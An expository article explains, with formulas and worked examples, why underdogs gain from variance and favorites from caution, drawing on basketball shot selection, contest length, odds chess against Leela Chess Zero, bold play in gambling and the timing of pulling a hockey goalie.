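# Risk-taking by underdogs and risk reduction by favorites in contests

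## Why does a weaker contestant gain from risk and a stronger one from caution?

In a contest that a side can only win or lose, the prize depends on who finishes ahead, not by how much. A basketball team gets one win whether it beats its opponent by one point or thirty. A contestant who wants the prize should therefore maximize its chance of finishing ahead, which is not always the same as maximizing its average score. The weaker side can often improve its chance by choosing a strategy with more variable results, sometimes even one that does slightly worse on average, while the stronger side can often improve its chance by choosing a strategy with less variable results. Economists have studied this pattern in models of competition for promotions, and sports analysts have studied it in decisions such as when a basketball team should shoot from long range.

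The favorite is the contestant more likely to win a contest that starts level, and the underdog is the one less likely to. These labels describe strength, so they stay the same when the score changes. The leader is whoever is ahead at the moment and the follower is whoever is behind, so an underdog can lead for a while. A side's margin is its final score minus its opponent's, so it wins when its margin is above zero. The mean of a score is its average over many repetitions. Variance measures how widely scores spread around the mean, and is the average of their squared distances from it. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and is easier to picture because it has the same units as the score.

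*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (Skinner and Goldman, 2015) illustrates the effect of variance with a shooting contest between two friends. Each takes ten shots, either all from the free-throw line, for two points each in this game, or all from the three-point line. One friend makes 60% of the short shots and 40% of the long ones. Both choices average 12 points, but the standard deviation is about 3.1 points for the short shots and 4.65 for the long ones. If the rival scores 14, the short shots win about 17% of the time and the long shots about 37%. If the rival scores 9, the short shots win 83% of the time and the long shots only 62%. The better choice therefore depends on how good the rival is.

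### The Z rule

In that example the two options had the same average. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, derived a rule that also covers options with different averages. He starts from a single type of play, worth *v* points, which a team runs *N* times and which succeeds with probability *p*. If every attempt is independent of the others, the play contributes to the team's score

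mean = *vNp*

variance = *v*²*Np*(1 − *p*)

and the contributions of different plays add up. Because the point value enters the variance as a square, high-value plays spread the score much more than low-value plays with the same average. A team that makes half its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots averages one point per attempt either way, yet the variance per attempt is 1 for the twos and 2 for the threes.

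The next step is from one team's score to the margin. Call the two sides A and B, with means μ and standard deviations σ. The expected margin for A is the difference of the means, μ_A − μ_B. The variance of the margin is the sum σ_A² + σ_B², since good or bad luck on either side moves the difference between them. If many plays remain, the central limit theorem applies: the total of many independent events follows an approximately normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, whatever the single events look like. And the chance that a normally distributed margin ends above zero depends on only one number, the expected margin divided by its standard deviation:

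Z = (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

A Z of 0 means an even chance of winning, 0.5 means a 69% chance, 1 means 84% and 2 means about 98%. Negative values mirror these, so −0.5 means 31%. Because the chance of winning rises with Z, a team deciding between two strategies can calculate Z for each and choose the one with the higher value.

The derivation assumes that plays are independent, an assumption analysts have debated for decades. Skinner and Goldman list evidence against it, including streaks in shooters' successes, lower accuracy under pressure and higher accuracy just after timeouts. They judge these correlations to be generally so small that other uncertainties would outweigh any correction for them.

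A larger standard deviation raises Z when the expected margin is negative and lowers it when the expected margin is positive. An underdog with an expected margin of −5 points and a standard deviation of 10 has a Z of −0.5 and wins 30.9% of the time. If it can raise the standard deviation to 15 without lowering its expected margin, Z rises to −0.33 and its chance of winning rises to 36.9%. Even if the riskier plan lowers the expected margin to −6, Z is −0.4 and the chance is 34.5%. The favorite's expected margin is +5, and its chance drops from 69.1% to 63.1% when the standard deviation goes from 10 to 15. It would gain by giving up a point of expected margin to cut the standard deviation to 5, since Z would then be 0.8 and its chance 78.8%. When the expected margin is zero, the standard deviation doesn't affect the chance of winning.

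Basketball analysts had made this argument qualitatively some years earlier. *Basketball's Bell Curve*, an article in the online *Journal of Basketball Studies*, considers an underdog that would lose 104–106 on average and recommends that it press on defense and shoot threes, even if it does these somewhat less well than it plays its normal game. A 1996 follow-up in the same journal, *What Strategies Are Risky?*, explains that pressing is risky because it often wins the ball and leads to points but also often gives up easy baskets.

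### When the extra spread is free

The calculation so far has let only one side choose its strategy. In practice both choose, but in the simplest case neither has to guess what the other will do. *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments* (Kräkel and Sliwka, 2001) models two people competing for a prize, each of whose output is the sum of ability, effort and normally distributed luck. Each picks a low-risk or a high-risk way of working and then decides how hard to work. With equal efforts, the abler contestant's chance of winning depends on Z, which here is the gap in ability divided by the standard deviation of the combined luck. Kräkel and Sliwka prove that more total variance lowers the abler contestant's chance, raises the weaker one's, and leaves two equally able contestants at 50%.

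Because the two variances add, each side's own choice pushes the total in the same direction whatever the other side does. Let the favorite be 5 points better on average, and let each side choose a standard deviation of 5 or 10 at no cost to its average score. The favorite's chance of winning is then:

| | Underdog chooses 5 | Underdog chooses 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Favorite chooses 5** | 76% | 67% |
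| **Favorite chooses 10** | 67% | 64% |

The favorite does better in the top row whichever column the underdog chooses, and the underdog does better in the right-hand column whichever row the favorite chooses, so they end up in the top right cell, at 67%. Given a wider range of variances to choose from, the favorite picks the smallest and the underdog the largest.

The claim that weaker contestants gain from risk and stronger ones from caution was made before it was proved. Kräkel and Sliwka attribute it to a 1988 article by the economist Sherwin Rosen, who was referring to a 1986 paper by Stephen Bronars. According to Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, Bronars was the first to analyze tournaments in which risk is an explicit strategic choice. His contestants move in sequence, and the follower tends to take the high-risk option to catch up while the leader prefers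 the low-risk one to protect the lead. Bronars was thus describing the current score, whereas Rosen's point, as Kräkel and Sliwka report it, was about ability. The same mathematics covers both cases, as Kräkel and Sliwka note, because the ability gap in their model can also be read as one contestant's lead over an equally able rival.

This result assumes that there are only two contestants, that their luck is independent, and that a change in risk doesn't affect how hard they work. If their luck is correlated or their effort changes, the advice for a favorite or an underdog can reverse. In larger fields, the number of prizes also matters. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* finds that a contestant gains from a riskier performance when fewer than half the entrants win, and from a safer one when more than half do.

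### What spread costs in average score

In real games, a team can rarely increase its variance without lowering its average score. A team that gives up its ordinary offense to shoot only threes will usually score less. In Skinner's main example, the underdog makes 50% of its twos and 30% of its threes. Per possession, it averages 1.0 points with a variance of 1.0 if it shoots twos, and 0.9 points with a variance of 1.89 if it shoots threes. Switching to threes lowers its average by 10% and raises its variance by about 90%. The favorite shoots only twos and makes 55% of them, so it averages 1.1 points with a variance of 0.99.

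Suppose the team is *s* points behind and each side has *N* possessions left. With twos it loses another 0.1 points per possession on average, and with threes 0.2. The variance of the margin is 1.99 per possession with twos and 2.88 with threes. So

Z₂ = −(*s* + 0.1*N*) / √(1.99*N*)

Z₃ = −(*s* + 0.2*N*) / √(2.88*N*)

Setting the two equal and solving for *s* gives *s* = 0.39*N*. The team should shoot threes when its deficit is more than about 0.39 points per remaining possession, and twos when it is less. Skinner found that this threshold agrees very well with an exact calculation over all possible scores when more than about ten possessions remain.

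The threshold comes from the standard deviation of the margin, which threes raise by a factor of √(2.88/1.99), or about 1.2. This 20% increase is smaller than the 90% increase in the team's own variance because the margin also depends on the opponent's luck, and because standard deviation is the square root of variance. Switching to threes therefore improves the team's chance of winning only if it increases the expected deficit by less than about 20%.

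Whether an underdog should gamble depends on how large its expected deficit already is compared with what the gamble adds to it. If the score is level with 100 possessions left, the team expects to lose by 10 with two-point shots and by 20 with three-point shots. Shooting threes doubles its expected deficit and lowers its chance of winning from about 24% to 12%. If the team is 10 points down with 20 possessions left, shooting threes increases its expected deficit by only 17%, from 12 to 14, and raises its chance of winning from about 2.9% to 3.3%. The team is the underdog in both situations but should gamble only in the second.

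The benefit of switching to threes depends heavily on how accurately the team shoots them. Had it made a third of its threes instead of 30%, the two kinds of shot would have averaged the same number of points, and switching at the start would have raised its chance of winning from 24% to about 28%. With accuracy just over three percentage points lower, the same switch halves its chance. Even the correct gamble late in the game only slightly improves a very poor position, and a team that takes it will still lose about 29 times in 30.

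Skinner explicitly accepts that the strategy with the best chance of winning can also lead an underdog to lose by more on average. He adds in a note that a coach might not see it that way, because a truly embarrassing loss could cost him his job. The prize for such a coach no longer depends only on who finishes ahead, so the Z rule does not address his problem.

The sharp switch from all twos to all threes is partly a product of the example. In real games defenses adjust, so a shot becomes less effective the more a team relies on it. Skinner gives a version in which the team makes 50% of its threes when it hardly ever takes them, and its accuracy on them falls by four percentage points for every additional tenth of its shots that are threes. The team then maximizes its long-run average score by taking about 21% of its shots from three-point range. Going from 21% to 25% lowers that average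 by only about 0.002 points per shot but raises the variance of the team's score by about 3%. An underdog that can adjust its mix gradually should therefore almost always take at least slightly more of the riskier shots, and a favorite slightly fewer, because a small shift barely lowers the average. In Skinner's exact solution, however, the share of threes rises markedly only when few possessions remain and the deficit is large.

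American football has a much wider range of gambles, and it also shows where the normal approximation breaks down. Skinner imagines a team that must gain a certain number of yards in its next *N* plays. It can choose between a run that gains 3 yards 90% of the time, a short pass that gains 10 yards 25% of the time, and a long pass that gains 50 yards 2% of the time. The average gains are 2.7, 2.5 and 1.0 yards. The long pass is the "Hail Mary", a name people now use for any move with a poor average result and a small chance of a very good one. By the Z rule, the team should run when it needs less than 2.8 yards per play, throw the short pass when it needs between 2.8 and 4.9, and throw the Hail Mary when it needs more.

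The lower threshold is accurate. The upper one is less so, as Skinner points out, because a team relying on the long pass generally needs just one to succeed, and a bell curve describes a single rare event badly. With ten plays to gain 50 yards, Z puts the chance of success at between 3% and 4% for both the short pass and the Hail Mary. Counting the outcomes directly gives about 8% for ten short passes and 18% for ten Hail Marys, so Z understates the advantage of the gamble. When a contest depends on a few rare, large events, counting the outcomes is safer than relying on Z.

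### A favorite that pays for caution

Conversely, favorites should sometimes give up points to make the result more predictable. Skinner's example is "Hack-a-Shaq", named after Shaquille O'Neal, who was notoriously bad at free throws. The defending team deliberately fouls a poor shooter, so the opponent gets two free throws, worth one point each, instead of a normal possession. The usual argument is that the opponent will score less this way if the shooter is bad enough. Skinner shows that the tactic can help a favorite even when the opponent scores more than it would from normal possessions.

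In his example, the favorite makes 55% of its twos, and the opponent makes 50% of its twos and 55% of its free throws. Fouling raises the opponent's average from 1.0 to 1.1 points per possession, which matches the favorite's, so the favorite no longer expects to extend its lead. But two independent one-point shots vary less in total than one two-point shot, so the opponent's variance falls from 1.0 to about 0.5. By the method used for the threes, fouling helps the favorite once its lead exceeds roughly 0.63 points per remaining possession. With ten possessions left, fouling reduces a ten-point favorite's risk of losing from about 0.7% to 0.5%. If the favorite is only five points up, fouling raises that risk from about 9% to nearly 10%, because losing its scoring advantage matters more than lowering the variance. Trailing teams also foul on purpose late in games, but they do it to get more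 possessions.

Skinner acknowledges that fouling with a lead is controversial in basketball, and he defends it with a simpler example. If the leading team must either concede one point for certain or allow a 50% chance at two, it should concede the point, because the average is the same and a comeback becomes less likely. Fouling has the most direct support when a team leads by three points in the last few seconds. Skinner and Goldman cite a 2006 study by Annis, who found that the leader should generally foul before the opponent can attempt a tying three-pointer, giving up two free throws that cannot tie the game by themselves.

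## Who gains from a shorter contest and who from a longer one?

A team can change its chances by changing the number of plays as well as the kind. Skinner writes that in 2011 basketball's Minnesota Timberwolves had almost no chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers over a seven-game series, but a decent chance of outscoring them in a single quarter and a nearly even chance over any 60 seconds.

One side's edge, *d*, is the average amount it gains on the other in a single event, so its expected margin after *n* events is *dn*. The variance of the margin also grows in proportion to *n*, so the standard deviation grows only with √*n*. Quadrupling the number of events quadruples the expected margin but only doubles the standard deviation, so their ratio, Z, doubles. Longer contests therefore favor the stronger side. A side that wins 40% of single games wins 35.2% of best-of-three series, 31.7%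 of best-of-five and 29.0% of best-of-seven.

A shorter contest helps the underdog, even though underdogs gain from variance and a shorter contest has less of it. Z is the ratio of the expected deficit to the spread of outcomes, and shortening the contest shrinks the deficit by a larger proportion than the spread.

### Being weaker and being behind

Once a contest is under way, one side usually has a lead, and the lead and the edge respond to time in opposite ways. Let *s* be a side's current lead (negative if it is behind), *d* its edge per event (negative if it is weaker), σ the standard deviation of the margin in one event, and *n* the number of events left. Then

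Z = (*s* + *dn*) / (σ√*n*) = *s* / (σ√*n*) + *d*√*n* / σ

The lead's contribution, *s*/(σ√*n*), shrinks as *n* grows, because luck can move the score further over more events. The edge's contribution, *d*√*n*/σ, grows with *n*. The table gives one side's chance of winning in each of the four possible situations, with a gap of four points, an edge of 0.1 points per event and a standard deviation of 1.41. These are the figures for Skinner's two teams when both shoot only two-pointers and an event is one possession for each side.

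| | 10 events left | 40 events left | 160 events left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker leader** | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| **Stronger follower** | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| **Weaker follower** | 13% | 18% | 13% |
| **Stronger leader** | 87% | 82% | 87% |

When the weaker side leads, it always gains from a shorter contest and its stronger opponent from a longer one, because additional events erode the lead and add to the stronger side's edge.

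A weaker follower does best with an intermediate number of events. Too few leave it no time to catch up, and too many let its opponent's edge add too much to the existing lead. The best number is *n* = *s*/*d*, where *s* and *d* are the sizes of the deficit and of the opponent's edge per event. Here that is 4/0.1 = 40, the point at which the expected further loss equals the existing deficit. The lead and the edge both count against the weaker follower, so it wants the sum of their contributions to be as small as possible. The product of the contributions is *sd*/σ², which doesn't depend on *n*, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal.

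A stronger leader benefits from both its lead *s* and its edge per event *d*, and its chance of winning is lowest when *s*/*d* events remain. If fewer remain, it should try to end the contest while its lead is still large compared with the luck to come. If more remain, it should extend the contest so that its edge can accumulate. The better team, when ahead, can therefore be right to run down the clock late in a game but wrong to do so earlier.

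A change in the number of events that raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's, so the two sides never both want the same change. To gain from a change, a side needs some control over the contest's length that the other lacks. The formula also assumes that the edge per event stays constant, but a weaker side that prolongs a war is often counting on the edge to change.

### Stalling in basketball

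Skinner considers a case where the underdog does control part of the clock. Both teams shoot only two-pointers, with the underdog again making 50% and the favorite 55%, and each normally takes 16 seconds per possession. The underdog can hold the ball for the full 24 seconds the rules allow. One possession for each side then takes 40 seconds instead of 32, so the number of possessions left falls by a fifth.

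Suppose each team has 100 possessions left, roughly a full game, and slowing down cuts that to 80. An underdog's chance of winning then rises from about 33.5% to 37.6% if it is four points ahead, from about 23.9% to 26.3% if the score is level, and from about 16.0% to 17.1% if it is four points behind. Slowing down helps even the trailing underdog because, under the formula, a weaker team four points down does best with 40 possessions left, and 80 is closer to that than 100.

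By the Z rule, this underdog should stall whenever its deficit is smaller than about 0.09 points per remaining possession. With 100 possessions left, it can be nearly nine points down and still gain by stalling. With 40 left, the limit is about 3.6 points, so a team four points down should play at its normal pace. Skinner's exact calculation gives a broadly similar result, with the underdog stalling when it leads and also when it trails slightly with plenty of time left.

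These gains assume that the underdog shoots as well when it stalls. Skinner notes that stalling helps in fewer situations if the underdog's accuracy falls. In the level game, the whole gain disappears if accuracy drops from 50% to about 49.4%, and for the team four points down it disappears at about 49.7%. Some loss seems likely, because a team that waits for the clock must pass up good shots that come early. The favorite can also respond by shooting sooner. If it cut its possessions to eight seconds, the game would return to its original number of possessions, although hurrying might lower the favorite's accuracy too.

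### Chess engines that start a piece down

In chess at material odds, the stronger player starts with fewer pieces and so is behind from the first move. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose developers run versions of it on the website Lichess that start without a knight, a rook or even a queen. A human master who plays one of these versions is the weaker player but starts ahead.

When a human with a material lead plays a chess engine, the length of the contest depends less on the number of moves than on the number of difficult decisions the human must make. Each one is a chance to make a mistake that the engine would be less likely to make. Exchanging pieces preserves the human's lead and leaves fewer difficult decisions, so the human should simplify the position and the engine should keep it complicated. Advantages in chess don't add up like points in basketball, so the formula gives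 only the direction of the effect, not its size.

At knight odds, the engine went from losing to grandmasters to beating them within a year. Lc0's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that David Navara won six games against it, lost two and drew two in March 2024. In December 2024 Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, won one, lost six and drew seven. The handicap was the same, but by then the developers had replaced the general network with one trained for odds games. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports that the new network also beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 14 wins, two draws and two losses, in an unofficial match played at 15 minutes each plus ten seconds per move.

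Larger handicaps haven't always been enough for human players to beat Leela. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, describes three matches against the engine by Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. He drew the match at queen odds, which was played at the very fast speed known as bullet. In blitz, he lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, with three minutes a side plus two seconds per move in the rook match. In 2026 the Lc0 project offered $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 blitz games in which the engine started without its queen and the player without a knight. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, came out ahead,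 by 20–14. Players who beat the engine needed more than 70 moves on average, and it often played for closed positions in which they could not easily turn their extra material into a win.

Slower games help humans who play the chess engine Leela (Lc0) at knight odds. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played eight such games in January 2025 with an hour on his clock plus 30 seconds per move. He won two, lost one and drew five, according to a forum thread titled *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Extra thinking time improves the human's decisions without reducing their number, so it shrinks the engine's edge on each one. The engine moves quickly at any time control, and the Lc0 project reported in early 2024 that additional time benefits the weaker player much more than the side giving odds.

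Even at slow speeds, an extra rook was not enough for most of the players in Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and prize money for wins and draws. Their average rating was 2166, around the level of a strong club player or national master. The engine won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew eight and lost five. The humans won by simplifying into winning endgames, and lost when the engine kept the position so complicated that they eventually overlooked something. No human won with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by another chess engine, and some lost with scores as high as 92%.

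These matches differ in opponents, speeds, handicaps and engine versions, so they cannot isolate the effect of a longer or more complicated game. The engine's design is better evidence, because an ordinary chess engine plays badly from a lost position. It chooses moves by assuming that the opponent will find the best reply. Against perfect play, a side without a queen loses whatever it does, so the search gives little preference to difficult positions over simple ones.

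The developers' earlier remedy was a setting called contempt, which Lc0 (2023) describes as using the difference between the players' ratings in the search. The engine's estimated chances of winning, drawing and losing then allow for a weaker opponent's errors. The developers found that the best settings hardly changed with the size of the handicap. Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) infers that the main goals are reasonable opening play and "avoiding forced piece exchanges", whatever the odds. The specialized network later learned to recognize difficult positions directly. Marcogio9 explains that its training games were between the older engine, with contempt switched on, and a program that imitated strong human players.

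Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much the opponent model matters. The engine's search builds a tree of possible moves and replies, and normally gives more and more of its attention to whichever moves turn out best for the player making them. Joshi kept that rule for the engine's own moves. For the opponent's moves, he let the search run normally for a set number of visits to a position and then froze the proportions in which it had tried each reply. From then on the search drew replies at random in those proportions, even when deeper analysis showed some of them to be mistakes. The engine could thus look further ahead for itself while still expecting an imperfect opponent. At queen odds against a fixed opponent, the engine's win percentages were:

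| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Frozen opponent replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary method, more searching eventually made the engine worse at odds chess. It kept improving with frozen replies, and Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points against humans online. When the engine played itself in normal chess using the ordinary method, both sides quickly exchanged pieces and headed for drawn endgames. Freezing the replies very early in the search made the games much more complicated. To come back from a deficit, an engine therefore needs an accurate model of its opponent's mistakes as well as superior skill.

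A weaker player who starts with more pieces may gain from a shorter game. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone with very little chess experience describes beating the chess engine when it started without its bishops and knights. After enough pieces had been traded off, the engine had so few possible moves that the commenter could check each one for danger. The commenter expected to lose if the engine started with two more pieces, because reaching that stage would take more exchanges and leave more chances to blunder.

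The engine does sometimes accept a short game. If the same position occurs three times, a player can claim a draw, and the engine generally allows this when it is still far behind. A draw is a good result for a side that expects to lose, but the engine is set up for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. Against weaker players, it therefore accepts draws in games it would probably have won by playing on. In Jerusalem it performed better, relative to its opponents' ratings, against the titled players, who were more willing to keep playing.

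### Bold play in unfavorable games

A gambler can choose both the length of the contest and the size of each bet. In the classic problem, a player starts with some money, makes even-money bets that each win with probability *p*, and stops on reaching a target or going broke. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analyzed this problem in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. Siegrist's article of the same name compares timid play, which stakes one unit every time, with bold play, which stakes everything the player has or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less.

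Suppose the player has ten units, wants 20 and wins 45% of bets. Bold play needs one bet and succeeds 45% of the time. For timid play, with *q* = 1 − *p*, the chance of getting from *x* units to *a* units is

((*q*/*p*)^*x* − 1) / ((*q*/*p*)^*a* − 1)

which here comes to about 12%. The difference is larger still for a distant target. A player who wants to turn ten units into 80 can win three doubling bets in a row about 9% of the time, whereas timid play succeeds less than once in a million attempts.

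Bold play works because the player bets less money in total on an unfavorable game. With a 45% chance of winning each bet, a player loses a tenth of every unit staked on average. The bold player stakes ten units once, for an average loss of one unit. The timid player makes about 76 one-unit bets before the game ends and loses about 7.6 units on average. Both finish with either nothing or 20 units, so a higher average must mean a higher chance of reaching 20.

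With a 55% chance of winning each bet, timid play becomes the better strategy. It succeeds about 88% of the time, while a single ten-unit bet succeeds 55% of the time. If the bets are exactly fair, both strategies succeed half the time. Dubins and Savage proved that, in general, bold play maximizes the chance of reaching the target when *p* is at most one half, and betting the minimum is optimal when *p* is at least one half. The bold player is like an underdog who wants as few events as possible, and the timid player with a favorable game is like a favorite who wants many.

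Their theorem for favorable games puts no limit on time. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) studies a player who must reach the target within a fixed number of bets, like a debtor whose loan shark will kill him if he misses the deadline. Suppose the player has a 55% chance of winning each bet and ten bets to turn ten units into 20. With one-unit bets, he must win all ten, which happens about 0.25% of the time, while a single ten-unit bet succeeds 55% of the time. This player is behind but favored on each bet, and patience helps him only if there are enough bets for his edge to make up the gap.

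Bold play remains optimal in several variants of the unfavorable game. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* lists some in which the target rises with inflation and others in which the player values early success more than late success. But in some unfavorable games with payoffs other than even money, a different strategy is better if the player prefers early success strongly enough.

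### The right to stop

A contestant that can choose when to end the contest can do better than one in a contest whose length is fixed in advance or depends on a target. Suppose an underdog wins 45% of rounds and can stop as soon as it is ahead, which wins it the contest. If at most three rounds are possible, it can win the first round, with a chance of 45%, or lose the first and win the next two, with a chance of 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 11.1%. Its total chance is 56.1%, which makes it the likelier winner. Without the right to stop, it would win a three-round contest only 42.5% of the time.

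With no limit on the number of rounds, let *h* be its chance of ever getting one round ahead. It can win the opening round, with probability *p*. Otherwise it is one round down and must gain two, one after the other, and each gain has probability *h*. So

*h* = *p* + *qh*²

An underdog that wins each round with probability *p* = 0.45 and loses with probability *q* = 0.55 can still win most contests if it alone decides when they end. If it can play as many rounds as it likes and stops as soon as it leads, its chance of winning, *h*, satisfies *h* = *p* + *qh*². The solutions are *h* = 1 and *h* = *p*/*q*, and the smaller one applies to an underdog. Its chance of winning the contest is therefore 0.45/0.55, or 81.8%.

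The 81.8% figure assumes that the underdog can keep playing however far behind it falls. If it must quit once it is ten rounds behind, its chance is still about 80%. If it must quit once it is three behind, its chance is about 67%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from being able to continue after a few early losses.

A second assumption is that the favorite can neither refuse another round nor resume the contest after the underdog stops. If the favorite may also stop when it is ahead, the first round decides the contest and the underdog wins only 45% of the time. If the favorite can demand more rounds after falling behind, the underdog can no longer end the contest by taking the lead. If only the favorite can stop and the number of rounds is unlimited, the favorite always wins, because a side that wins 55% of rounds is certain to get ahead eventually.

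## How early should a losing hockey team pull its goalie?

An ice hockey team normally plays with a goaltender and five skaters. A team losing late in a game can pull its goalie, which means replacing the goaltender with a sixth skater. The extra attacker makes the team more likely to score, but the empty net increases its opponent's chance of scoring even more. So the move lowers the team's expected margin and raises the variance, like the underdog's switch to three-pointers in basketball.

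Art Ross, coach of the Boston Bruins, usually gets credit for the idea of pulling the goalie. In a 1931 playoff game, his team trailed the Montreal Canadiens by a goal with a minute left, and he called his goaltender, Tiny Thompson, to the bench. Nobody scored again, and Boston lost 1–0. The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* (2022) describes this as the first use of the tactic in the National Hockey League (NHL), although teams at other levels had already tried it. For most of the following decades, NHL coaches also waited until about the last minute.

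### Asness and Brown's model

Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, worked out when a team should make the move. Clifford Asness is a hedge fund manager and Aaron Brown teaches mathematics at New York University. They divide the game into ten-second intervals and assume that at most one goal falls in each. The chances come from the 2015–16 NHL season, with neither team short of players through penalties:

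| In ten seconds | Trailing team scores | Leading team scores | Nobody scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goalie in** | 0.65% | 0.65% | 98.70% |
| **Goalie out** | 1.97% | 4.30% | 93.73% |

Pulling the goalie makes the trailing team three times as likely to score and its opponent more than six times as likely. The trailing team's expected margin per minute falls from zero to −0.14 goals, and its variance becomes almost five times as large. As with the Hail Mary, one or two rare events decide the result, so Asness and Brown count the outcomes directly.

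The measure of success here is points in the league standings. A win is worth two points, and a loss in normal time is worth none. A team that loses in overtime still gets one point, so a tie at the end of normal time is worth 1.5 points on average if both teams are equally likely to win from there.

Let *V*(*S*, *t*) be a team's expected points when its margin is *S* goals, *t* seconds remain and it makes the best choice from then on. At the end, *V*(*S*, 0) is 0 for a team that is behind, 1.5 for a tie and 2 for a team that is ahead. For every earlier moment,

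Out(*S*, *t*) = 0.9373 *V*(*S*, *t* − 10) + 0.0197 *V*(*S* + 1, *t* − 10) + 0.0430 *V*(*S* − 1, *t* − 10)

In(*S*, *t*) = 0.9870 *V*(*S*, *t* − 10) + 0.0065 *V*(*S* + 1, *t* − 10) + 0.0065 *V*(*S* − 1, *t* − 10)

and *V*(*S*, *t*) is the larger of the two. The calculation starts with ten seconds left and works backwards.

Suppose a team is one goal down with ten seconds left. It gets points only if it scores, and a tie is worth 1.5 points on average. With the goalie out, its chance of scoring is 0.0197, so it expects 0.0197 × 1.5, or about 0.030 points. With the goalie in, it expects 0.0065 × 1.5, or about 0.010 points, a third as many. With 20 seconds left, the same method gives 0.057 points for pulling now and 0.039 for waiting ten seconds, so pulling now yields only about one and a half times as many points.

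Subtracting one equation from the other shows why the advantage shrinks. For a team one goal down, pulling for the next ten seconds is better than waiting when

0.0132 × (value of a tie − value of being one down) > 0.0365 × (value of being one down − value of being two down)

Pulling the goalie raises the losing team's chance of scoring by 0.0132 and its opponent's by 0.0365. The team should therefore pull when a tying goal would help it more than about 2.8 times as much as a goal against would hurt it. In the last seconds a goal against does almost no harm, because a team that is one down is nearly certain to lose anyway. With more time left, a one-goal deficit is easier to make up, so a goal against hurts more.

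Asness and Brown find that a team one goal down should pull its goalie with 6:10 left, a team two down with 13:00 left, and a team three down with 23:40 left, late in the second of the three 20-minute periods. If a team that is two down scores with more than 6:10 left, it should put its goalie back until that point. No time is too early for a team four or more down, though Asness and Brown admit that such cases stretch their assumptions much further.

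Because the risk of conceding is large, the recommendation looks reckless to most spectators. For a team one goal down with 6:10 left, the rates in the table give these chances for the next goal:

| | Trailing team scores next | Leading team scores next | No more goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never pull** | 19% | 19% | 62% |
| **Pull at 1:00** | 23% | 31% | 45% |
| **Pull at 6:10** | 29% | 62% | 9% |

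Pulling the goalie with 6:10 left instead of 1:00 raises the team's chance of scoring next from 23% to 29%, but doubles the opponent's chance from 31% to 62%. Pulling early is still worthwhile because most of the extra goals against come in games the team would have lost anyway.

If only the next goal mattered, the best time to pull the goalie would be with about 4:50 left. The best time is earlier in the full model because a team that concedes and falls two behind can sometimes still recover.

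A team that follows the model gains about 0.05 points per game, or 4.18 over an 82-game season, compared with a team that never pulls its goalie. Four extra points would have put two more teams into the 2016 playoffs. The gain is smaller compared with a team that already pulls its goalie in the last minute or two. Asness and Brown guess that the worst teams would gain about 0.066 points per game and the best about 0.033, because weak teams trail more often.

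### Why low scoring calls for an earlier pull

If every scoring rate in the model doubles, the best time for a team one goal down to pull its goalie moves from 6:10 before the end to about three minutes. If every rate halves, it moves to more than twelve minutes. Time matters in the model only because goals can be scored in it, so doubling the rates has almost the same effect as doubling the time left. In a low-scoring game, a team that waits is likely to lose because neither side scores again.

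WTOP News' *Goalies are under siege as the NHL save percentage dips* (2026) reports that NHL games have averaged more than six goals in each of the past four seasons, and that goaltenders were stopping a smaller share of shots than in any season since 1994. If every rate in the model were 10% higher, the recommended time to pull the goalie would be about 5:35 instead of 6:10.

### Do the scoring rates hold for earlier pulls?

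The model's main weakness is that it applies scoring rates from late pulls to much earlier ones. Its even-strength rate comes from 126,425 minutes of play, but its rates with the goalie out come from only 2,206. Most of those 2,206 minutes fell near the end of games, at moments coaches had chosen, often with their best attackers on the ice.

A long spell without a goalie would probably go less well. Dave Hakstol, who coached the Seattle Kraken, told The Spokesman-Review that shifts last about a minute, so a coach who pulls the goalie with three or four minutes left must also send out a second group of attackers. *Scoring dynamics across professional team sports* (2013) finds that the NHL scoring rate climbs to more than three times its average at the end of games, and suggests that pulled goalies may be responsible. The rise therefore cannot show how much play would change late in games if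 teams kept their goalies in.

Asness and Brown test their result by lowering only the trailing team's chance of scoring with the goalie out. If that chance is 25% lower, the best time to pull the goalie is still about four minutes before the end. It must be 60% lower before waiting until the last minute becomes about right. The extra attacker would then add very little, raising the team's chance of scoring in ten seconds from 0.65% to only 0.79%.

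An earlier draft put the two teams' chances of scoring with the goalie out at 1.18% and 2.58%, both about 40% too low, and recommended pulling the goalie with 5:40 left. The statistician Michael Lopez noticed the mistake, and correcting it moved the recommended time by only 30 seconds. The result therefore depends less on how often goals are scored with the net empty than on each team's share of them.

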